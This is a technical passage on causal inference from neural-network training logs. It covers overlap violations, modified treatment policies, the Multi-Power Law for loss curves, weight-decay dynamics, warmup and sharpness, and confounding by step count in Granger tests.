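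Neighbouring steps help more when the change under study is small. Suppose the gradient norms between steps 4,900 and 5,100 range from 0.8 to 1.2. The log then contains many comparisons for a reduction from 1.0 to 0.9. For a reduction to 0.5, the only relevant rows may come from the end of training, when the weights and the learning rate are very different, so a prediction for step 5,000 is again extrapolation. Some values may be impossible at every step. If the software clips gradients at 1.0 and logs the norm after clipping, no row can show a larger value, and the violation for those values is structural.

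Overlap, also called positivity, must hold at every combination of the controls. Adding covariates may reduce confounding but makes overlap harder to satisfy, as Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*. Training is an extreme case. An analyst worried about confounding would like to control for the weights and the batch. Apart from any randomness inside the network, these together determine the gradient exactly, so controlling for both would leave no variation in the gradient norm, just as the learning rate has none once the step count is known.

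### Changing the population or the question

In *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010) review the usual responses and describe them all as trading some closeness to the original question for identifiability.

An analyst can restrict the population to units with overlap. Zivich and colleagues could drop the subgroup of 15 and estimate the effect in the other three subgroups, which all contain treated and untreated people. An analyst studying the gradient norm could drop the stretches of training where the norm changes too fast for neighbouring steps to be comparable. For the learning rate, this restriction would remove every step in the log, because none of them has overlap.

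The alternative is to keep the population and change the quantity being estimated. A modified treatment policy changes each unit's actual treatment by a rule, such as a 10 per cent reduction, and this needs less overlap than assigning everyone the same value. Hoffman and colleagues require that any history that can occur with a given treatment can also occur with the modified treatment.

Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, and US states passed laws to let laypeople such as relatives and bystanders obtain it. In *When effects cannot be estimated*, Rudolph, Gimbrone and colleagues (2021) set out to measure how these laws affected overdose deaths in 2018, using county data from 47 states and Washington, DC. The obvious quantity to estimate is the difference in the death rate between having a law everywhere in every year and having none anywhere in any year.

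The timing of the laws left too little overlap for that. Every state had a law by 2017, so no states remained as controls for the last six to enact one. In 2007, the first year of the data, all states but one had a very small estimated probability of enacting a law. Rudolph and colleagues warn that an estimate made despite this would rely on extrapolation, or on a few unusual states to represent many others.

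They therefore asked what would have happened if each state had enacted its law one year later. The rule changes a state's treatment only in the first year of its law:

$$d_t = \begin{cases} 0, & \text{if the law is in force in year } t \text{ but was not in year } t-1,\\ a_t, & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a_t$ is 1 if the state actually had a law in year $t$ and 0 if not. States enacted their laws at different times, so the data can show how a state with a similar history fared without a law for another year. Under the new definition, Rudolph and colleagues found no sign of practical violations in any year.

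Rudolph and colleagues estimated that a one-year delay would have led to 1.51 more deaths per 100,000 people aged 12 and over, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that includes zero (−0.16 to 3.18). They advise against a causal reading because unmeasured confounders remain and a law in one state may affect deaths in neighbouring states.

The study also shows how a choice of controls can reduce overlap. When the researchers modelled the laws by county, the estimated probability of having a law was below 0.01 or above 0.99 for 33 per cent of counties. Removing the state-level controls cut that share to 0.1 per cent. But those controls included whether the state had a Good Samaritan law, which protects people who call for help at an overdose. Many states passed the two kinds of law at about the same time, so without that control the estimate would have mixed their effects. It was better to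 model the decision by state, since state legislators made it, and no state then had an extreme probability. A training log has a similar structure, because its 10,000 rows all follow from one choice of schedule.

The corresponding policy for the running example could delay the schedule by 100 steps, which would change the learning rate at step 5,000 from 0.000587 to 0.000604. The change is only 3 per cent, but the new rate has probability zero at that step. A delay of a single step would fail for the same reason. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* gives the general condition that any treatment the policy can produce must also be possible in the observed data given the same history. With one fixed schedule, only a policy that leaves every learning rate unchanged meets this condition.

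Zivich and colleagues explain that in that situation, the data identify only the "natural course", the average outcome under the treatments that units actually received. For a training log, this is the loss curve that the analyst already has.

Incremental effects cannot show how the learning rate affects the loss under a fixed schedule, even though identifying them does not require overlap. They multiply each unit's odds of treatment by a constant instead of fixing the treatment. Under a fixed schedule, the odds of each rate at a given step are either zero or infinite, and multiplying by a constant changes neither. The method would therefore leave every rate unchanged and give an effect of exactly zero, however strongly the learning rate affects the loss.

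A modified policy can work for the gradient norm, because reducing the norm by 5 per cent at every step mostly produces values that also occur at neighbouring steps. Clipping is harder to study this way because it sets every norm above a limit to exactly that limit, a value that an unclipped log will almost never contain.

### Accepting bounds

An analyst who wants to keep the original question can report a range of possible answers. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, derive such a range for a two-valued treatment and an outcome between 0 and 1. Where overlap holds, they estimate the effect as usual. If a unit could receive only one treatment, its average outcome under the other is unknown and could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The width of the range therefore equals the share of such units. If 10 per cent of patients could receive only one treatment,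 the width is 0.1, and the range can exclude zero if the effect among the rest is large enough.

No unit with a fixed schedule could have received the doubled rate, so the share is 100 per cent. Suppose the network is a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and assume that its loss cannot exceed 10.8, the value for uniform guessing, although a diverging run can exceed it. The loss at step 5,000 under the doubled rate then lies between 0 and 10.8. Since the observed loss is 2.6, doubling the rate changes it by between −2.6 and +8.2. These bounds are valid, but they only restate the assumed range of the loss.

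Koo and colleagues, in a paper from August 2026, obtain narrower bounds for modified treatment policies by limiting how fast the average outcome $\mu$ can change:

$$|\mu(a') - \mu(a)| \ \le\ K\,|a' - a| .$$

For a treatment value $a'$ without support in the data, they take the nearest supported value $a$ and let the outcome at $a'$ differ from the outcome at $a$ by at most $K$ times the distance between the two values. They prefer this to redefining the policy, which they say "moves the goalposts", a phrase they borrow.

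With each step as its own group and $K = 1{,}000$, the loss at step 5,000 under the doubled rate lies between 2.00 and 3.17, within 0.59 of the observed 2.59. The two ends are the predictions of models 2 and 1, respectively. The range is informative only because of $K$, which the log provides no basis for choosing. Koo and colleagues calibrate $K$ from the slopes between pairs of points in the same group, but a step with one learning rate has no pairs. The range is also centred on the observed loss, so for any $K$ it includes zero effect and cannot show whether a higher rate would help or harm.

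Treating the step count as a continuous variable would hide the fact that each step has only one learning rate. Koo and colleagues define the supported region as the convex hull of the observed points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and caution that this can fail when the true support is not convex. The schedule is a curve in the plane of step count and learning rate, but its hull includes the space beneath the curve. Half the scheduled rate at step 5,000 falls inside the hull, so the software would count it as supported even though that rate never occurred at that step.

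The bounds are more useful for the gradient norm. Koo and colleagues compared the bounds with a standard estimator that extrapolates without warning, using simulations with 500 to 5,000 observations. Under a policy that reduced one of two treatments by 30 per cent, the standard estimator's nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 60 to 98 per cent of the time. Coverage depended more on how much of the policy fell outside the supported region than on the sample size. The new intervals reached at least 95 per cent coverage in every reported setting, although coverage fell to 93 per cent when the researchers set $K$ to a quarter of its correct value.

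In their application to pesticides, exposures to several classes of pesticide were strongly correlated among 259 women in California. A 20 per cent cut in all seven classes kept at least 97 per cent of the women within the supported region. A 5 per cent cut in neonicotinoids alone moved a quarter of them outside it, because few women had low exposure to that class and high exposure to the others. The standard method found a protective effect at every size of cut. The bounds, with $K$ near its calibrated value, excluded zero only for cuts below 5 per cent, where the estimated effect was negligible. Similarly, gradient norm, weight norm and loss tend to move together in training logs, so lowering one while holding the others fixed can produce a combination that never occurred in the run.

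### Relying on a model

The remaining option is to extrapolate and defend the model used to do so. This can give a definite answer for a single fixed schedule, but the answer is only as reliable as the reasons for choosing that model. Goodness of fit can't justify the choice, since models 1 and 2 fit equally well. The reasons have to come from theory or from other runs in which experimenters varied the schedule.

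An analyst can estimate the effect of one small change in learning rate without a second rate in the log, by using the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. If the gradient norm at step 5,000 is 1, the first-order approximation for plain gradient descent implies that doubling the learning rate for that update alone should lower the loss on that step's batch by about 0.0006 more. The estimate holds only while the update is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear. The analyst also cannot add up 5,000 such estimates to predict the effect of doubling the rate from the start, because each altered update changes the weights at which the next gradient is computed.

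## The learning rate acts through its whole history

Each update starts from the weights that all earlier updates produced, so the state of a network depends on every learning rate it has trained with. In the running example, the learning rate is 0.0005 at step 500 and again at step 5,500. Lags show only that the rate is rising at the first step and falling at the second. The previous five rates average 0.000497 and 0.000501. But the summed learning rate,

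$$S_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\eta_\tau ,$$

is about 0.125 at step 500 and 4.18 at step 5,500.

The sum matters because a small gradient-descent update approximates moving continuously down the slope of the loss for a time $\eta_t$, so $S_t$ is roughly how long the network has been descending. A network trained at a constant rate of 0.001 would reach a sum of 4.18 after 4,180 steps, and its loss should then be close to that of the running example at step 5,500.

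The step count is a poor substitute for $S_t$ because it gives every update the same weight. During warmup, $S_t$ grows with the square of the step count, while the last 1,000 steps of the run add only 0.01 to a total of 5.0.

### The Multi-Power Law

Two runs with the same sum usually have similar losses, but a gap remains that depends on when the learning rate fell. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, model both parts. With $w$ as the last step of warmup, their formula for the loss of a language model at any later step is

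$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,S_t^{-\alpha} - B\sum_{k=w+1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,G\!\left(\eta_k^{-\gamma}\,S_{k,t}\right), \qquad G(x) = 1-(1+Cx)^{-\beta},$$

where $S_{k,t}$ is the sum of the learning rates from step $k$ to step $t$.

- $L_0$ is the loss that the network would approach if the learning rate stayed at its peak forever.
- $A\,S_t^{-\alpha}$ is the part of the loss that training has yet to remove. It shrinks as a power of the summed learning rate, including warmup.
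- The last term is the benefit of past reductions in the learning rate. A reduction eventually lowers the loss by $B$ times its size, and $G$ is the fraction of that benefit realized so far. $G$ rises towards 1 as more learning rate accumulates after the reduction. The factor $\eta_k^{-\gamma}$ lets the speed of this response depend on the new rate.

Luo and colleagues derived the last term from a single large cut in the learning rate, training at 0.0003 for 8,000 steps and then at 0.00009. The first 3,000 steps after the cut add 0.27 to the sum of learning rates, the same as 900 more steps at the higher rate. Comparing this run at equal sums with one that stayed at the higher rate shows how much the cut itself lowered the loss. With a missing minus sign restored in the exponent, their fitted curve gives a gap of about 0.05 after 100 steps, 0.07 after 1,000 and 0.08 after 3,000. Five lags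 of the learning rate stop changing five steps after the cut, so they cannot account for the growing gap.

If every reduction took full effect at once, $G$ would equal 1 and the last term would simplify to $B(\eta_w-\eta_t)$. The current learning rate and the summed rate would then be enough to predict the loss. But this simpler version predicts a sudden drop in loss at the cut, whereas the measured loss fell gradually.

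The law has seven constants, which the researchers estimated from three runs for each model size. Two lasted 24,000 steps, one with a constant rate and one with cosine decay. The third lasted 16,000 steps and cut the rate to 30 per cent of its starting value partway through. They used the fitted law to predict the loss curves of other runs, including warmup-stable-decay schedules, cuts to 10 and 60 per cent, and constant and cosine schedules three times as long. The table compares its predictions with those of the Momentum Law, an alternative formula in which the response to a cut is exponential.

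| Model size (parameters) | Mean absolute error, Multi-Power Law | Mean absolute error, Momentum Law | $R^2$, Multi-Power Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0039 | 0.0047 | 0.9975 |
| 100 million | 0.0038 | 0.0068 | 0.9982 |
| 400 million | 0.0053 | 0.0071 | 0.9971 |

The high $R^2$ mostly reflects the general fall in loss, so the absolute errors are better evidence. They are about four or five times the standard deviation between random seeds, which the researchers found to be 0.001. The law also predicted runs in which the learning rate repeatedly rose and fell, although its derivation assumes a rate that only falls.

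In a stronger test, Luo and colleagues used the law to search for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. They found a long plateau followed by a decay to almost zero, a shape that none of the fitted runs had. Networks trained on this schedule consistently reached a final loss more than 0.02 below that of cosine decay. Because this result compares runs with different schedules, it is evidence about the effect of the schedule itself (question A). The law also closely fit a single log from OLMo, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, but a log from one schedule cannot provide the same evidence.

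The law is less reliable at higher peak rates and over long runs. It also represents warmup only by the sum of its learning rates. The main experiments all used the same warmup, so they don't show whether two warmups with the same sum but different shapes lead to the same loss.

Luo and colleagues gave the formula some theoretical support by deriving nearly the same law for gradient descent on a quadratic loss. They assumed that the curvature in different directions and the gradient noise follow certain power laws. Their law lacks the factor $\eta_k^{-\gamma}$, however. They suspect that changing the learning rate in real networks also changes the curvature of the loss, which is constant for a quadratic.

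### Effective learning rates

The same update changes a network less if its weights are large. A normalization layer, for example, rescales the output of the layer before it, so doubling all the weights in that earlier layer leaves the network's output unchanged. The effect of an update to the earlier layer therefore depends on the size of the update relative to the size of the weights, often called the effective learning rate.

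In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) extended the Multi-Power Law by replacing the scheduled learning rate with the effective one. They fitted both versions to two runs trained with the Muon optimizer, taking the effective rate from one group of weights, and held out the last 20 per cent of each loss curve. Using the effective rate lowered the average prediction error from 0.0265 to 0.0210, but the error fell in only one run, from 0.0422 to 0.0270, and rose in the other, from 0.0108 to 0.0149. Two runs are too few to show that the effective rate is generally better.

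In another experiment in *Puro-2B*, the researchers had to keep raising the scheduled rate to hold the effective rate at about 2 per cent while the weights grew. Someone who saw only the scheduled rate in the log might think the updates were becoming more aggressive, although their size relative to the weights was constant.

The effective rate depends on the weights, so it is not an exact function of the step count and cannot simply replace the scheduled rate as a control. An unusually large gradient can change the weights, which changes the effective rate at later steps. A regression that controls for those later rates may remove part of the gradient norm's effect on the loss (question B).

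### Why gradient norms can rise as the learning rate falls

The learning rate schedule affects the gradient norm through the size of the weights, which depends on past learning rates. Defazio (2025) traces this effect in four steps in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*.

1. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every update. With a weight-decay coefficient $\kappa$, the update is $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t g_t - \eta_t\kappa\,\theta_{t-1}$.

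2. If a normalization layer directly follows a layer, scaling that layer's weights up or down does not change the loss. The gradient therefore has no component along the weights and is at right angles to them.

3. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared size of the weights after the update is

$$\lVert\theta_t\rVert^2 = (1-\kappa\eta_t)^2\,\lVert\theta_{t-1}\rVert^2 + \eta_t^2\,\lVert g_t\rVert^2 .$$

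Weight decay shrinks the first term, and the gradient adds the second.

4. The two effects balance when $\lVert\theta_t\rVert = \lVert\theta_{t-1}\rVert$. Leaving out a tiny term in $\kappa^2\eta_t^2$, this happens when

$$\frac{\lVert g_t\rVert}{\lVert\theta_{t-1}\rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{\eta_t}} .$$

The ratio at which the two effects balance therefore rises as the learning rate falls. With $\kappa = 0.1$ in the running example, it is 14 at the peak, 20 at step 5,500 and 37 at step 7,750, and it tends to infinity as the learning rate approaches zero. The actual ratio falls behind this value because a low learning rate also slows the changes in the weights. In an image network that Defazio trained with cosine decay, the ratios of the normalized layers quickly approached the predicted value and followed it for most of training. Near the end, the predicted ratio rose steeply, and the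 actual ratios also rose steeply but lagged behind it.

The main language-model experiment used a network with 120 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens with AdamW and cosine decay. The derivation holds only approximately for AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient. The gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training.

Defazio's fix makes the weight-decay coefficient proportional to the current learning rate:

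$$\kappa_t = \kappa\,\frac{\eta_t}{\eta_{\max}}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{2\kappa_t}{\eta_t}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{\eta_{\max}}} .$$

The learning rate cancels, and the balance point stays constant throughout the run. In the language model, the fix removed most of the rise in the gradient norm, stopped the weight norm from falling rapidly and lowered the loss. The experiment changed the proposed mechanism directly, so it is much better evidence than a correlation in a log. In the image network, the fix removed the steep final rise but left a slow upward trend that began much earlier, which must have another cause.

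The gradient norm does not rise late in every run. *K2-V2*'s gradient norm declined in the second half of training, and Defazio reports that a run of 10 billion tokens is too short to show the rise. Where the rise does occur, the falling learning rate raises the gradient norm and helps lower the loss, so the two metrics are negatively associated even if neither affects the other.

### How long the weights remember

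The size of the weights responds to the schedule with a long delay. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, write the current weights as a sum of the initial weights and all past updates, each shrunk by the weight decay applied since. Under a schedule, the fraction of an update from step $\tau$ that remains at step $t$ is

$$\prod_{k=\tau+1}^{t}(1-\kappa\eta_k) \approx e^{-\kappa\,(S_t-S_\tau)} .$$

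The summed learning rate also determines how quickly the effects of earlier updates fade from the weights. With $\kappa = 0.1$, an update loses half its contribution after about 6,900 steps at the peak rate of 0.001. Over the whole running example, $\kappa S_t$ reaches 0.5, so the contribution of the initial weights shrinks to 61 per cent of its original size. In the last 1,000 steps, existing contributions shrink by only 0.1 per cent.

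This may be why Defazio needed a long run. At the lowest peak rate in the search, 0.001, a run of 10 billion tokens would keep almost 40 per cent of its initial weights, while a run of 200 billion would keep practically none. At the highest peak rate, 0.02, even the shorter run would lose its initial weights, so this explanation holds only if the peak rate was fairly low.

Kosson and colleagues also model how the size of the weights approaches its balance point under a constant learning rate. If the updates are random and uncorrelated, the root-mean-square weight $\rho_t$ follows

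$$\rho_t^2 = \rho_\infty^2 + (\rho_0^2-\rho_\infty^2)(1-\kappa\eta)^{2t},$$

where $\rho_0$ is its initial value and $\rho_\infty$ its value at balance. In their experiments on language models, the weights approached balance faster than this formula predicts. They suggest that the cause is momentum, the part of the optimizer that averages recent gradients, combined with correlation between successive gradients. The delays calculated above are therefore probably too long for a real run, although they would still greatly exceed five steps.

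#### A simulation without a loss

The late fall in weight norm does not require a network to learn anything. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, simulated a vector of 1,000 numbers that starts at zero and follows

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\left(\kappa\,\theta_{t-1} + z_t\right),$$

where $z_t$ is fresh normal noise with variance 1. There is no loss, no data and no normalization layer. At a constant learning rate, the size of the vector levelled off at about 0.71, as theory predicts. With a short warmup and cosine decay, it rose and then fell towards the end, as weight norms do in real training with AdamW.

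Chou ran each simulation for 10 half-lives, where one half-life is the time weight decay takes to halve a weight at the peak learning rate. The curves looked the same even when the number of steps differed by four orders of magnitude, because their shape depended on the length of the run relative to this half-life. The schedule and random updates can make the weight norm fall late in training by themselves, so such a fall is weak evidence that the network has entered a new phase of learning.

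Chou disagrees with Defazio about the role of right angles. In Llama-type models, most layers are not directly followed by a normalization layer, so step 2 of the derivation does not strictly apply to them. Chou trained an image transformer with AdamW modified so that the part of each update at right angles to the weights could not change the weight norm. The model reached 77.15 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.45 for ordinary AdamW, and the weight and gradient norms were almost the same.

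Momentum may explain this result. It makes each update resemble recent ones, which are already part of the weights, so the update has a component along the weights. In Chou's formula for a related optimizer, this overlap accounts for about 95 per cent of the growth in the squared weight norm at a typical momentum setting. The experiment therefore casts doubt on the geometric explanation, at least for this kind of network, but not on the effect of the schedule. Chou's own theory also has a balance point that falls as the learning rate falls, and it leads to the same correction of weight decay.

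### Warmup and curvature

The schedule also affects the curvature of the loss. Sharpness is the curvature in the steepest-curving direction, or formally the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. If the sharpness is $h$ and the weights are a distance $x$ from the minimum in that direction, gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t h_t)\,x_t .$$

When $\eta_t h_t$ exceeds 2, each update overshoots the minimum by more than the previous one, and the loss rises. The sharpness threshold is therefore $2/\eta_t$. In the running example, under plain gradient descent, this threshold falls from 4,000 at step 500 to 2,000 at the peak learning rate, then returns to 4,000 at step 5,500.

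In 2024, Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, studied what happens as warmup lowers this threshold. They adapted a model in which sharpness also changes:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \eta_t\,(a - b\,x_t^2) .$$

The constant $a$ is the natural tendency of sharpness to rise or fall, and $b$ is positive. Once the threshold falls below the sharpness, $x_t$ starts to grow and the loss rises. When $x_t^2$ exceeds $a/b$, sharpness begins to fall. If it falls far enough, training becomes stable again at the higher learning rate. Kalra and Barkeshli call this episode a catapult. If the learning rate is too high for this recovery, training fails.

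The pattern in the log depends on the network. Where sharpness naturally rises, as in standard transformers with normalization layers, it repeatedly meets the falling threshold and stays close to $2/\eta_t$ for the rest of warmup. Where sharpness naturally falls early in training, there may be only one or a few separate catapults, or none if warmup is slow. Adam has a similar threshold for a sharpness measure that accounts for how it rescales the gradient. Across several types of network, Kalra and Barkeshli found that warmup helped mainly by allowing training to tolerate a higher peak rate. Lengthening warmup at a fixed peak rate helped only slightly.

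The threshold is 4,000 at both step 500 and step 5,500, but by step 5,500 the network has already trained at the peak learning rate, where the threshold was 2,000. If warmup pushed the sharpness down to that level, the sharpness at step 5,500 depends on how much it has risen since, which the current learning rate does not indicate.

Kosson and colleagues later analyzed warmup through the relative size of updates instead of sharpness, while studying μP, a set of rules for transferring a learning rate from narrow networks to wide ones. They compared two language-model runs with the same product of learning rate and weight decay, but one run had a learning rate 16 times lower and a weight decay 16 times higher. Its relative updates began at one sixteenth the size of the other run's and gradually caught up. Weight decay had in effect added a warmup that would not appear in the logged learning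 rate.

In the same study, extending linear warmup from 10 to 50 per cent of training did not reproduce the benefit, but adding an exponential warmup largely did. The researchers conjecture that linear warmup raises the learning rate too quickly at the start. This suggests that the shape of warmup matters as well as the sum of the learning rates, at least for these language models. The extra warmup was unnecessary for their image networks.

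### Which functions of the schedule to control for

Two steps in the running example have the same learning rate. The table compares them on several functions of the schedule that can affect the loss or the gradient norm. The weight-decay coefficient is again 0.1, and the noise row comes from applying Chou's simulated system to this schedule.

| Function of the schedule | Step 500 | Step 5,500 |
|---|---|---|
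| Current learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Mean of the previous five rates | 0.000497 | 0.000501 |
| Summed learning rate | 0.125 | 4.18 |
| Total reduction since the peak | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Initial weights remaining | 99% | 66% |
| Expected weight norm from noise alone | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Highest learning rate so far | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

The controls must capture the combined effect of these functions of the learning rate's history on the gradient norm and the loss to remove the schedule's confounding. The Multi-Power Law includes a power of the summed rate and a delayed response to every past reduction. The weight norm depends on a sum over past updates, with each update's contribution fading as $e^{-\kappa(S_t-S_\tau)}$. Curvature may depend on the highest rate so far and the time since the network trained at that rate.

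A short window of lags covers too little of this history. At the peak rate, the learning rates over five lags sum to 0.005. When $\kappa = 0.1$, an update's contribution to the weights falls to 37 per cent of its original size only after the learning rates sum to 10, twice the total for the whole run. Additional lags don't help much within one phase because they soon become redundant.

A short lag window can still recover $S_t$ for some schedules. In the cosine phase, $S_t$ is a straight line plus a sine wave, so a linear combination of an intercept, the step count and a few lags reproduces it exactly. These columns cannot reproduce $S_t$ during linear warmup or linear decay, where it is quadratic in the step count. Even in the cosine phase, the law uses $S_t^{-\alpha}$, which is not a linear combination of these columns.

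The remaining error can still produce a false positive. If $\alpha = 0.5$, the step count and lags explain 96 per cent of the variance of $S_t^{-\alpha}$ during the running example's decay phase. Suppose both metrics contain this term, scaled to fall by 1 over the phase, plus independent noise with variance 0.01, and neither metric affects the other. The unexplained part of the term has a variance of only 0.0016, but the conditional Granger test with five lags of each metric gives an $F$ of roughly 45, compared with a threshold of 2.2.

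Controlling for the exact functions would require values for $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $C$, which the schedule does not supply. For question B, a sufficiently flexible curve in the step count can approximate every function in the table without these constants, because each is an exact function of the step count when the schedule and optimizer settings are fixed. The curve needs the most flexibility just after training starts and around any abrupt change in the learning rate, where $S_t^{-\alpha}$ or the response to a reduction changes fastest. It cannot capture differences between runs, such as two runs with the same schedule reaching the sharpness threshold at different steps.

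## The cumulative processes that step count stands for

A function of step count flexible enough to capture the schedule's effects also absorbs anything else that changes steadily during training. Frisch and Waugh quote Bradford Smith, who recommended in 1925 that economists add time as a regressor and who thought of a time variable as "the combined effect of otherwise unmeasured factors". They also quote Mordecai Ezekiel, who warned in 1930 against attributing changes to time-varying factors when those changes have other causes.

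How much confounding the step count removes depends on what these unmeasured factors are. Some are deterministic drivers (the schedule, data plan and optimizer settings), which are fixed before training and take the same values in every run of a recipe. Others are run-specific states, such as the size of the weights, which also change during training but follow a different path in each run.

### Deterministic drivers other than the learning rate

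Engineers sometimes plan to increase the batch size partway through a run. For a batch of $B$ independently drawn examples, the expected squared gradient norm is

$$E\lVert g_t\rVert^2 = \lVert G_t\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B},$$

where $G_t$ is the gradient averaged over all possible examples and $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of single-example gradients. Suppose that at step 6,000 the first term is 0.2 and the second is 0.8. Doubling the batch size halves the second term, so the typical gradient norm falls at once from 1.0 to about 0.77. The updates also become less noisy, which usually lets the loss fall further over the following steps.

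The gradient norm therefore drops first and the loss follows, which is the order a Granger test detects. With Adam, the smaller norm does not cause the lower loss, because scaling every gradient down by 23 per cent would barely change the updates once Adam's running averages had adjusted.

Repeated data also affects both metrics. If a language model assigns the correct next token a probability $p$, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the token's score is $p-1$. A second pass over the same text might raise $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11, and the size of the derivative falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Defazio notes that gradient norms often approached zero by the end of training on older benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, where networks were trained on a small dataset for many passes. Large language models are often trained on each example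 only once, and noise in the data keeps their gradients from vanishing.

A planned change of data mixture, such as from web text to code, can shift both metrics because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Longer contexts give the network more preceding text to predict from, which tends to lower the loss.

Adam's bias correction is a less obvious driver. Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of the gradient and another, $v_t$, of its square. Both start at zero, so Adam corrects them before each update:

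$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

Adam moves each weight by about $\eta_t\,\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$. At the first step, $\hat m_1$ equals the gradient and $\hat v_1$ equals its square, so every weight moves by the full learning rate. After a few dozen steps, $\hat m_t$ averages over many batches, so with the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and gradients that are pure noise, the typical movement is only 23 per cent of the learning rate. The logged learning rate does not show this change. The bias-correction factors are exact functions of the step count, but the averages $m_t$ and $v_t$ depend on the run's gradients.

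At a fixed batch size, the number of tokens seen and the number of steps remaining determine each other, so they predict the loss equally well. But the network learns from the tokens it has seen, while the number of steps remaining affects the metrics only through settings that the engineers derived from it, such as the learning rate decay.

### States that differ between runs

Doubling the weights of a layer that feeds directly into a normalization layer halves their gradient. Under plain gradient descent, the layer's effective learning rate is therefore proportional to $\eta_t/\lVert\theta_t\rVert^2$. Suppose two runs compute the same function at step 5,000, but this layer's weight norm is 100 in one and 110 in the other. The layer's gradient is 9 per cent smaller in the second run and its effective learning rate is 17 per cent lower, so that run's loss will probably change differently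 from then on. The weight norm thus affects both the current gradient norm and the future loss, even though the two runs have the same step count and scheduled learning rate.

Curvature affects the two metrics more directly. In a direction with curvature $h$, at a distance $x$ from the minimum, the loss exceeds its minimum by $\tfrac12 hx^2$ and the gradient has size $h|x|$. If one run has twice the curvature of another at the same distance, its excess loss and gradient are both twice as large.

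Adam's running averages carry the effects of unusual batches forward. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a single gradient ten times its normal size raises $v_t$ by about 10 per cent and makes later updates about 5 per cent smaller. Half of the increase in $v_t$ remains after 693 steps. Such gradients occur at different steps in different seeds because the order of the data differs. The averages also carry part of any effect of the gradient norm on later losses (question B), so controlling for them could remove some of that effect from the estimate.

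Networks also acquire skills at different times. Once a network learns to solve one kind of example, the loss and gradient from those examples shrink, for the same reason as with repeated data. Hu and colleagues studied modular-addition runs that used the same training recipe but converged at very different times.

### What a function of the step count absorbs

Suppose several deterministic drivers contribute $f_1(t), f_2(t), \dots$ to the loss. A flexible enough function of the step count can absorb their sum but cannot separate their contributions. Absorbing the sum is enough for question B but not for question A, the effect of the schedule, because the learning rate is one of the drivers.

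Planned changes are often abrupt, and smooth curves fit them poorly. If both metrics drop by 0.2 halfway through a run, a cubic in the step count explains 86 per cent of the resulting variance in each. That leaves a variance of 0.0014. If each metric also has independent noise with variance 0.01, the residuals have a correlation of 0.12, which in a log of 10,000 rows is about 12 standard errors from zero.

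The training configuration gives the exact step of each planned change, so the analyst can add an indicator that switches from 0 to 1 at that step. This fully removes a lasting shift, although a gradual response may need extra terms. If the engineers changed the data mixture and the context length at the same step, the indicator absorbs both changes.

Run-specific states are harder to remove. The path of a state $S$ in run $r$ has two parts:

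$$S_r(t) = \bar S(t) + d_r(t).$$

Here $\bar S(t)$ is the average over many runs of the same recipe, and $d_r(t)$ is run $r$'s deviation from that average. A function of step count shared by all runs can remove only the average path.

The deviation alone can produce a false positive. Suppose that, in one run,

$$X_t = f(t) + d_t + u_t, \qquad Y_t = g(t) + d_t + v_t,$$

where $d_t$, $u_t$ and $v_t$ each have a variance of 0.01, $u_t$ and $v_t$ are independent noise, and $d_t$ rises and falls over about 500 steps. Neither metric affects the other. Suppose also that the analyst knows $f$ and $g$ exactly and subtracts them, so that no confounding by deterministic drivers remains. The residuals still have a correlation of 0.5. A Granger test with five lags of each metric gives an $F$ of roughly 140, compared with a threshold of 2.2.

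When fitted to a single log, the curve follows that run's path, including any part of the deviation that changes slowly enough. Dummies for blocks of 100 steps would remove most of $d_t$ here, along with any real effect that acts as slowly, but they could not remove a deviation that lasted only 20 steps.

### The assumption behind CD-NOD

One method of causal discovery builds the use of time as a control into its assumptions. In CD-NOD, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, add a time index $C$ to the observed variables. Each observed variable follows

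$$V_i = f_i\big(PA^i,\ g^i(C),\ \theta_i(C),\ \varepsilon_i\big),$$

where $PA^i$ are its direct causes among the observed variables, $g^i(C)$ are hidden confounders, $\theta_i(C)$ are parameters that may change over time, and $\varepsilon_i$ is independent noise.

Their central assumption, pseudo causal sufficiency, is that every hidden confounder is a smooth function of time. Each confounder's value is therefore fixed at any given moment, so conditioning on $C$ removes its influence. The algorithm starts with links between all variables, including $C$. It removes the link between a variable and $C$ if they are independent given some set of the other variables. It then removes the link between two observed variables if they are independent given some set of the others, which may include $C$. Huang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with unlimited data, the algorithm recovers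 the correct links between the observed variables.

The procedure can also detect time-driven confounding. If two variables are dependent given every set of the other observed variables, but become independent once $C$ is added to one of those sets, they share a hidden function of time. Huang and colleagues stress that the test must allow for nonlinear dependence on time. Adding the step count as one linear column does not do this.

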